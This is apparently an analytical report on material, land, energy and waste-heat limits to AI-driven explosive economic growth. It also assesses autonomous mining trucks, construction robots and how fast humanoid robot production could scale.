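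Scrap now supplies roughly a third of the metal in new steel, aluminium and copper. Much of it is factory offcuts, and recycling these reduces waste but doesn't replace metal that has gone into products. In 2011 a United Nations panel led by Graedel estimated that recyclers recover about half of the copper in discarded products, 40–70% of the aluminium and 50–90% of the steel. For 34 of the 60 metals studied, they recover less than 1%. If copper products last 30 years, recyclers recover half the metal and demand grows 3% a year, scrap from discarded products can meet about 21% of demand. Mines now supply about 82% of copper demand, close to the remaining 79%.

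Contamination also lowers the value of scrap. Shredded cars contain copper wire, and ordinary steelmaking can't remove copper once it has dissolved in the steel. A few tenths of a percent can make steel crack during rolling, so mills dilute the scrap with purer iron or make products that tolerate more copper, such as reinforcing bars. *Sustainable metals* describes most recycling today as downcycling, in which the metal loses quality. Contamination would be less of a problem in a boom, when mills would have plenty of new metal for dilution, than in an economy that relied mainly on scrap.

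Rare-earth magnets are especially hard to recycle because each product contains only a small one and the alloys differ. After 2010, companies announced at least seven recycling plants, but Sprecher and colleagues found that output remained negligible. They estimate that a new operation needs five to eight years to reach even 40 tonnes a year from computer hard disks. Cheap robots could remove one obstacle, since a single magnet is rarely worth paying a person to extract.

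### Less material per product and in total

Manufacturers often find ways to use less material in each product. The first aluminium drink cans weighed about 85 grams, and today's weigh about 13. But total material use can rise if people buy many more products, partly because lighter ones are cheaper.

Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas studied this effect in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2017). In a simplified version of their argument, each kilogram of material provides k percent more service every year, and the price of the service falls at the same rate. If the price elasticity of demand is e and incomes grow at rate g, total material use grows at about

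g − (1 − e)k

With k at 5% and e at 0.5, material use grows by 0.5% a year when incomes grow by 3%, and by 27.5% when they grow by 30%. Total use falls only if progress in saving material is fast compared with economic growth and cheaper products don't attract too many extra buyers.

Magee and Devezas applied their full model to 57 materials and technologies and found none in which technical progress alone was enough to reduce total use. They also compared world use of various materials in 1960 and 2010 and found that it had fallen for only a few, including asbestos and mercury, which are toxic, and wool, which lost much of its market to synthetic fibres.

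World totals also show no sign of an economy that grows without using more material. The UN International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reports that extraction of all materials, including crops, fuels, sand and metals, rose from 31 billion tonnes in 1970 to an estimated 107 billion in 2024. Extraction per unit of world output fell by about 30% between 1970 and 2000 but has hardly changed since, because output and extraction have both roughly doubled. About half the weight extracted is sand, gravel and similar minerals, so the totals are weak evidence about any particular metal.

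Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *More from Less* (2019) that the United States now uses less material even as its economy grows. By 2015, American use of steel was about 15% below its peak, aluminium 32% and copper 40%. McAfee credits competition, which rewards companies for saving on materials, and new technology that lets them do so.

The anthropologist Jason Hickel replied that these figures leave out much of the metal in imported goods. If a factory moves from Ohio to China, the American figures no longer include the steel it uses, even when Americans buy the finished product. McAfee considers net imports of finished goods too small to explain the declines. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (2015), by Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues, avoids the problem by assigning materials to the country that uses the finished goods. It finds that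 a country with 10% more GDP typically uses about 6% more material. If that relationship held over time, 30% economic growth would raise material use by about 17% a year, doubling it every four and a half years.

Even if McAfee is right about the United States, the country is a poor guide to rapid industrial growth because it is rich and spends much of its extra income on services. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, primary metals' share of output would be more than ten times what it is today. Halving the metal in every product would still leave that share more than five times today's level.

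## How much land and surface energy expansion would need

New factories, mines and power stations need land as well as metal. The growth models treat land as a fixed factor. Satellite maps and farm statistics show how much land there is and what now occupies it.

### How the world uses its land

This table's figures for farms, forests and other land are for 2023 and come from *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

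| Use | Million km² | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 32 | 25% |
| Cropland | 16 | 12% |
| Forest | 40.5 | 31% |
| Other land, such as deserts, glaciers and cities | 41.5 | 32% |
| Hectares with any building (overlaps the rows above) | 5.4 | 4% |
| Mines (overlaps the rows above) | 0.145 | 0.1% |

The building figure comes from European Commission satellite data, which divide the world into one-hectare squares. *Scalable Analysis of Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) counts 537 million squares that contain some building. Since a square with a single shed counts in full, the area under roofs is much smaller than 537 million hectares. But this kind of map largely misses paved yards, ports, quarries and runways, according to OECD's *Built-up area*.

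The figure for mines comes from *A data-driven approach to mapping global commodity-specific mining land-use*, which counts mining land broadly. Maps that trace only the pits, dumps and plants, and leave out the ground between them, show less than half as much land. Coal and gold account for 44% of the larger figure.

There is no good world total for industrial land. *Mapping 10-m Industrial Lands across 1000+ Global Large Cities, 2017–2023* (2025) covers 1,093 cities but leaves out smaller towns and isolated plants. A generous guess is that industry occupies a tenth of the hectares that contain buildings, or about 0.5 million km². Industry and mines together would then occupy about half a percent of the world's land.

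### Land for an economy 10 or 100 times larger

A rough estimate can start by assuming that industry, mines and energy use all grow in proportion to output, and that solar farms supply all the energy. The world uses about 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 190 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. If panels cover a third of a solar farm and convert a fifth of the light, the farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of land after losses. Meeting today's energy use would take 2 million km² of solar farms.

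| Land needed, million km² | Today's output | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial sites | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Mines | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Solar farms | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 2.6 | 26 | 265 |
| Share of all land | 2% | 20% | 204% |

Energy collection takes up three-quarters of the total land required. An economy ten times today's size would fit, mostly on desert and pasture, but one a hundred times today's size would need twice as much land as there is.

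Better technology could greatly reduce the land needed. Electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers, so an electrified economy might need half as much energy for the same output. If solar farms also produced twice as much energy per square metre, they would need a quarter of the land shown in the table. Solar farms for the hundredfold economy would still cover 88% of all land, which is implausible because farms and forests need land too. Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate that there is room for a hundredfold expansion looks optimistic if most of the energy comes from solar farms on land.

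The figures for mines could be too low, because poorer ore would mean more digging per tonne of metal. They could also be too high, because a solar economy would need little coal and an industrial boom wouldn't need ten times as much gold.

Land would also have to be converted faster than at any time on record. Output growing at 30% a year would reach ten times today's level in just under nine years. In the last of those years, solar farms would need another 4.6 million km² to keep pace, about six times the increase in the world's cropland between 2001 and 2023.

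Solar developers could afford to buy out most farmers. At 10 watts per square metre and an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a hectare of solar farm would earn about $35,000 a year. FAO puts agricultural production at almost $900 per hectare. Farmers also raised output per hectare by over 60% between 2001 and 2023, while total farmland shrank by about 2%.

### Why good sites run short first

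A data centre or factory needs a strong grid connection, and many factories also need plenty of water. Trucks, trains or ships have to reach the site, and the ground has to be firm and unlikely to flood. The people nearby, or their government, have to allow the project. A desert with plenty of sunlight and empty space may lack all of these.

Each requirement further reduces the available land. If a fifth of the world's land is close enough to a strong grid, a third of that has enough water, half of what remains is suitable ground, and half of the communities there are willing, then less than 2% of land, or about 2.2 million km², meets all four requirements. These fractions are only illustrative, but if they were right, an economy ten times larger would run out of good industrial sites while most of the world was still empty. Developers can create more good sites by building power lines, pipes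 and roads, so the shortage would mostly cause delay and higher costs.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the data centres due to open in 2026 could be late. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the 2026 capacity showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The causes of delay include limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.

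### What land prices show

Prices measure more directly how scarce well-placed land has become. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger assembled house prices for 14 rich countries, going back to 1870 where records allowed. After inflation, prices hardly changed until the mid-twentieth century. They then rose by about 2% a year on average, and by 2012 they were roughly three times their 1900 level.

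A house price covers both the building and the land under it, so Knoll and colleagues used construction costs to separate the two. They attribute about 80% of the increase in house prices since 1950 to land. This estimate assumes that land initially made up half of a house's value. If it made up only a quarter, land would still account for more than 70% of the increase.

Eden and Kuruc's evidence that other inputs can replace natural resources leaves out urban land, whose price has risen sharply. However, falling interest rates can raise land prices even when yearly rents stay level. Residential land prices were flat for decades before the Second World War despite rising incomes and populations, probably in part because railways and trams were opening up new land around cities.

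Planning rules explain part of the high price of land in some cities. Gyourko and Krimmel (2021), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, studied vacant plots that American builders bought between 2013 and 2018. They compared the price of a plot where a house may be built to the value of an equal area of extra land around an existing house. The difference measures the value of the right to build when permission is scarce.

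An earlier version of the study by Gyourko and Krimmel puts this gap at over $400,000 for a quarter-acre plot in the San Francisco area, $150,000–200,000 around Los Angeles, New York and Seattle, and just over $100,000 around San Jose. The gap also tends to be larger where rules are stricter, according to a separate survey. Governments could remove this kind of scarcity without creating any land, although existing residents often want the rules.

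Industrial companies could usually afford such prices. At the San Francisco rate, a chip plant on 100 hectares would cost about $400 million extra, or 2% of the cost of a $20 billion plant. Being refused a site would be a bigger problem for the company than the price.

### Local opposition in 2025 and 2026

Many American communities have begun to refuse data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months, according to Fortune (2026).

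TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. That was still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

These totals include short delays as well as cancellations, whereas another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that, by Relae's count, community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

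In November voters passed, or were on course to pass, 33 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). Supporters of data centres won only one vote, in North Dakota. New York has become the first state with a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

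Solar farms need far more land than data centres and have faced organized opposition for longer. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, found at least 888 state and local restrictions on wind, solar and related projects by the end of 2025. They also found 567 projects that had met significant local opposition, 322 of which included solar. Developers or officials have cancelled about 40% of the contested projects, though not always because of the opposition, according to the Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy* (2026).

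State governments can overrule local ones, but local opposition sometimes persists. Virginia no longer lets its localities ban solar farms (Yancey, *Rural counties reluctant to embrace solar farms run the risk of state*, 2026). In Indiana, faster permitting failed to overcome one community's resistance (Gearino, *To Block Solar Energy Projects, One Community Lumped Them in With Junkyards*, 2026). Communities also change their minds. Officials in Bannock County, Idaho, unanimously lifted a ban on clean energy because they wanted economic development (Canary Media, *In rare reversal, Idaho county overturns ban on clean energy*, 2026).

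So far, opposition has not stopped solar power from growing quickly. Webb and Norman report that output from large American solar farms rose by a record 34% in 2025, above the threshold for explosive growth in a whole economy. But wind and solar together supplied only 17% of the country's electricity. While developers need little land, they can avoid counties that oppose solar farms. That would be much harder if solar farms had to cover 15% of the world's land, as in the tenfold case.

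### Sunlight and waste heat

Even where everyone consents to expansion, the amount of sunlight and the buildup of heat set outer physical limits on energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the land they cover.

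Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon growing energy use would reach such limits. If energy use grows at a continuous rate r, the time left is

t = k / r, where k = ln(limit / today's use)

Using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth corresponds to a k of 9.1, or about 13 doublings of energy use. Producing enough waste heat to bring the planet's surface to 100 °C corresponds to a k of about 10, or a little over 14 doublings. At 15% growth a year, the surface would reach that temperature in 67 years. Deuterium, a hydrogen isotope found in seawater, could power fusion reactors for longer than that, so fuel would not run out first.

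The 67-year figure is based on all energy use growing at 15% a year from the start. That is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, which consumed only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is roughly a sixth of total energy use, so data centres account for about 0.25% of the total. If only data centres' energy use grew at 15% a year and all other use grew at 2%, the boiling limit would be more than a century away.

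Even that requires a growth rate that never falls. Aluminium output has doubled about 13 times since 1900, so a small industry can expand that much, but aluminium's growth slowed sharply along the way. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list electricity prices and more efficient computing among the things that could slow AI's demand for energy.

The boiling limit is also slightly too high, because the formula leaves out the greenhouse effect and so starts from an Earth at −18 °C. Starting from the actual average of about 15 °C removes one doubling.

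The limits are more reliable than the dates, and people would want to stop increasing energy use long before the oceans boiled. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) calculates how much energy use would warm the Earth by 7 °C and 12 °C. The table adds a figure for 1 °C, calculated by the same method, and two limits for solar power on land, based on the assumptions of the area estimate.

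| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms on all land | 65 | 6.0 | 16 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1 °C | 85 | 6.4 | 17 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 7 °C | 600 | 9.2 | 24 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12 °C | 1,100 | 10.1 | 27 |
| All sunlight that reaches the land surface | 1,200 | 10.3 | 27 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 | 35 |
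| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 11,000–22,000 | 13.4–14.4 | 35–38 |

The warming figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Such feedbacks would probably make the warming two or three times larger, so the first degree could come after about five doublings.

At ordinary growth rates, these limits are far off. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) sets a limit of 7 °C of warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat combined, and finds that an economy growing by 2% a year would reach it within a few centuries at best. Explosive growth would reach the same limits within two or three decades. Using less energy per unit of output would allow more growth before then. If energy use grew two-thirds as fast as output, nine doublings of energy use would support more than thirteen doublings of output.

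If the economy and its energy use both grew a hundredfold, solar farms like today's would not fit on the world's land. Nuclear fission or fusion would need far less land, but the waste heat would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C before feedbacks, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Nachtrieb and Smith (who works for the rocket company Blue Origin) call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step", but they don't estimate its cost.

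## Autonomous mines, construction robots and automated factories in use

Machines already do some mining, building and manufacturing without an operator. Mining is the most advanced of the three, because a haul truck repeats the same trip all day on roads closed to the public. Construction robots mostly do one step of a job, and even highly automated factories employ many people.

### Driverless trucks, trains and drills

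GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. The table compares this with the firm's earlier counts, as Mining Technology reported them.

| July | World | China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

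China's fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years, while the number of trucks elsewhere rose by about a fifth. The 2025 article forecast a world total of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the count passed that within a year.

The 2026 count includes trucks that can run without a driver but don't yet. Suppliers give higher figures. The Chinese company EACON has fitted its system to about 3,500 trucks, mostly for Chinese mines (Edstrom, 2026, *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*). Its competitor CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Together, these figures are about 40% higher than GlobalData's count for all of China. Some of those trucks may not be in service yet, and GlobalData may have missed others.

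Only about 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, ready for autonomy or remote-controlled, according to another GlobalData estimate reported by Mining Technology.

The longest record of use comes from the Pilbara, an iron ore region in Western Australia, where Rio Tinto began trials in 2008. By about 2024 the company had more than 360 driverless trucks there, 84% of its fleet, and nearly 40 autonomous drills, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Controllers in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, each watch about 25 trucks. Driverless trains 2.4 kilometres long take the ore to port (Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*). A round trip averages about 800 kilometres and 40 hours, including loading and unloading. Rio Tinto put the cost of automating the trains at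 $940 million.

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, or 8% of a year, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. The trucks gain the extra time mainly by working through breaks and shift changes. Matthew Holcz, the head of the company's Pilbara mines, later put the overall productivity gain at about 15%, and iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains* gives an earlier company figure of 12%. All these figures come from Rio Tinto itself, but they are consistent and modest.

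An economy growing at 30% a year grows by 15% in about six months, so a one-off gain of this size would not support explosive growth for long. The gain also raises a mine's output only if the trucks were limiting it. The larger benefit for a fast-growing industry is that new trucks no longer need new drivers.

Driverless trucks have also made mines safer. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, describes four years of records from BHP's Jimblebar mine, also in the Pilbara. The rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% as the mine introduced autonomous trucks.

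### The jobs people still do

Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto mine with just over 50 driverless trucks, has about 400 people on site at any one time. People still operate the excavators, loaders and bulldozers, and manufacturers are only now developing versions that need no operator. Driving 50 trucks in twelve-hour shifts would take about 100 people on site. By that rough calculation, automating the trucks removed about a fifth of the workforce.

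The machines also need help when conditions change. The BBC's reporter saw rough ground stop a couple of the trucks, and others have lost their grip on wet roads. In one serious accident, a driverless train hit a broken-down train that workers were repairing, but the workers got out of the way in time.

Underground mines are harder to automate than open pits. *LHD operations in sublevel caving mines* compared manual and semi-autonomous loaders working in the same parts of a Swedish iron ore mine. The manual machines carried 0.34 tonnes more per load on average, though the difference was not consistent.

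### Electric fleets in China

The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run around the clock, according to Mining Technology. Binder uses the same four-to-one ratio for robots and workers. Trials of autonomous trucks began in April 2020 with converted diesel trucks. In May 2025 the mine introduced 100 battery-powered trucks with no cabs, and automatic stations change their batteries in about five minutes.

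The most detailed test also took place at Yimin. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie et al., 2024) describes running five 220-tonne trucks with one electric shovel and one bulldozer. Each truck made up to 35 trips a day, compared with 26 for trucks with drivers.

Human crews lost two hours a day to shift changes, so running the driverless trucks for 24 hours instead of 22 accounts for a 9% gain. The other 23% came from more trips per hour, because the driverless trucks had higher speed limits, lined up faster at the shovel and spent less time waiting. Better scheduling might have helped human drivers too, so the test probably overstates the effect of removing them. Some of the researchers worked for Waytous, which develops autonomous mining systems.

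China is well ahead in electric trucks. EACON's system runs on more than 1,500 battery-powered trucks, up from 800 in March 2026. At the Zhundong coal mine, 120 of them share 28 charging points. Skillings reports that the truck maker Tonly has signed an agreement for another 800 electric driverless trucks in Xinjiang. In the Pilbara, BHP and Rio Tinto (2026) were testing only two battery-powered trucks in June, but Fortescue is due to receive 360 autonomous ones by 2030. Electric trucks would let the mining industry keep expanding even if oil ran short.

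### Construction robots

Productivity in American construction has been falling for decades. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The number of homes built per worker also stagnated or fell, so faulty price statistics can't explain the whole decline.

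*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, finds that most construction robots do a single step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. A building site changes every day, whereas a warehouse can be laid out to suit robots and stay the same for years.

Solar farms are among the easiest sites for construction robots because the work is repetitive. Built Robotics, an American company, makes a machine that positions and drives the steel posts that hold the panels. The power company AES said in 2024 that its Maximo robot could install panels in about half the usual time. Crews still lay the cables and connect the farm to the grid.

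Other robots have matched or beaten people at a single task. In 2021 a team led by the Chinese technology company Baidu reported that its autonomous excavator had loaded material for more than 24 hours without help, about as fast as an experienced operator. The maker of SAM, a bricklaying robot, advertised about 3,000 bricks a day, compared with roughly 500 for a bricklayer, but a person still had to tidy the mortar and build the corners. Near Austin, Texas, ICON printed the concrete walls of 100 houses for the homebuilder Lennar. Printing took about three weeks per house, and ordinary crews built the foundations and roofs.

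Most of these speeds are companies' own claims, and they cover only the robot's task. If a task takes up a share s of a project's duration and a robot does it k times faster, the new duration as a share of the old one is

1 − s + s/k

If a task takes 30% of a project's time and robots do it three times faster, the project takes 20% less time (0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8). Even infinitely fast robots would save only 30%. They might save nothing if the task already ran alongside a slower one.

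An economy that could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year without delays would grow by about 63% a year if all capital took two years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time. Making 30% of each project go three times as fast would raise growth to about 69% a year, and making every step go three times as fast would raise it to about 91%.

### Lights-out factories and industrial robots

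A lights-out factory runs for long periods with nobody inside. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots have been making other robots since 2001. They reportedly run for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. Such factories work best when they make the same product for years, because engineers have to program every movement in advance.

Most industrial robots work this way. In Rivière and Denain's example, a robot arm welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. The federation put China's robot density in 2023 at 470 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or only about one robot for every 21 workers. That was higher than Germany's or Japan's density. South Korea had the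 highest, with about one robot for every ten workers.

Robots that adapt to what they see are rarer. They work best in warehouses, where Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items of many shapes at close to human speed and signals a person for help when it fails. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Assembly is much harder. In the best attempt at building flat-pack furniture that Rivière and Denain found, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws.

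Better robot hands might not change manufacturing much, because factories have already divided most work between specialized machines and people who mainly think and check. But cheaper, more adaptable robots could help smaller factories that can't afford custom production lines. They would matter even more in a boom, when companies would constantly set up new lines.

### What humanoid robots can do

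Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output had been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the trend, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

A few humanoids do factory work. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. The task is hard for robots because the connectors are on flexible cables. The American company Figure showed a humanoid sorting parcels for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

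Slow robots can still be a good investment. At a quarter of human speed, the robot in Binder's example would pay for itself in about six months instead of six weeks, which is still very quick for industrial equipment.

Reliability matters more, because it limits how many robots one person can look after. If a robot plugs in 360 connectors an hour with 99% reliability, and a person takes five minutes to correct each failure, one person could look after only about three robots. At 99.9% reliability, one person could look after about 33.

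Robots also struggle with unfamiliar objects and places. Most demonstrations use a robot trained for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain consider this the main obstacle to wider use. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes a wide gap between what pilots have shown and what would make commercial sense on a large scale.

### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. They estimate how many humanoids the world could be making a year by the end of 2030:

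| Humanoids a year | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if suppliers expand aggressively |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

One estimate of humanoid robot production is based on past surges in demand, including those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which output grew each year rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives 10 to 30 million a year. Estimates based on factories and parts were lower.

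A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

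The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so existing factories could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any reducers. Making reducers doesn't require a clean room, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 10 to 30 times as many by 2030 if demand surged. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

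The floor space estimate is shaky. It is based on RoboFab, an American plant with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the plant could make 6,000, but it currently makes only 150 to 500. But car factories do produce about as many vehicles per square metre as the estimate assumes for robots.

If each robot replaced four workers, 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, or about 1% of the world's workforce. Replacing most human labour would therefore require either many years of production at that rate or much faster growth in production.

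Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of full automation. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build more robots, and they assume ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, so their figures are better suited to the first few years than to a boom already under way.

Costs could also fall quickly. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles. A thousandfold increase in production would then lower the price to about $11,000.

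### Whether automated building could remove the limits

Binder argues that existing machines are already good enough and lack only a capable controller. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. If AI could control excavators, cranes and simple robot arms as well as people do, these machines could do a wide range of jobs, even without perfect mechanical hands.

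Mines can automate some existing trucks instead of replacing them. Norton Gold Fields in Australia runs six Komatsu trucks that engineers converted to EACON's system. But Rio Tinto took about sixteen years to automate 84% of its Pilbara trucks, and the Yimin mine took five years to go from its first trials to a large fleet. Adoption can be much faster once suppliers have a system that works, as its recent growth in China shows.

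Chen and colleagues still have to adjust their software with local data at every mine, a process they call cumbersome. An AI that could learn a new site as quickly as a skilled worker would avoid most of that work. Binder's argument assumes such an AI, so today's difficulties are better evidence about when it might arrive than about what it could do.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot business whose technology worked but which made little money, partly because people had to maintain the machines. The speaker adds that Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough cars and get approval to use them. Robots that could repair other robots would solve the maintenance problem, but they would have to diagnose faults nobody had planned for, which is harder than driving a fixed route.

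Automation would help most where skilled labour is the limit. Robots that could install chipmaking tools might have prevented much of the delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab, and robots that could wind transformers would let manufacturers expand without training new workers. Robots would not make concrete harden much faster, and driverless trucks would not have helped Resolution Copper while its land exchange was in court.

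### How close machines are to building machines

No factory has yet made a complete copy of itself. FANUC's robots make other robots, but the company still depends on suppliers for materials and electronic components, and on people to design and maintain its production lines. Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at its own factory. The RepRap, a hobbyist's 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but not its motors or electronics, and a person has to assemble it.

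Even a robot factory that needed no people would supply only a small part of what an automated economy has to build, because machines would also have to make the mining trucks, furnaces and buildings. At the Yimin coal mine, trucks haul coal without drivers, but people still work in the factories that make the trucks and their batteries.
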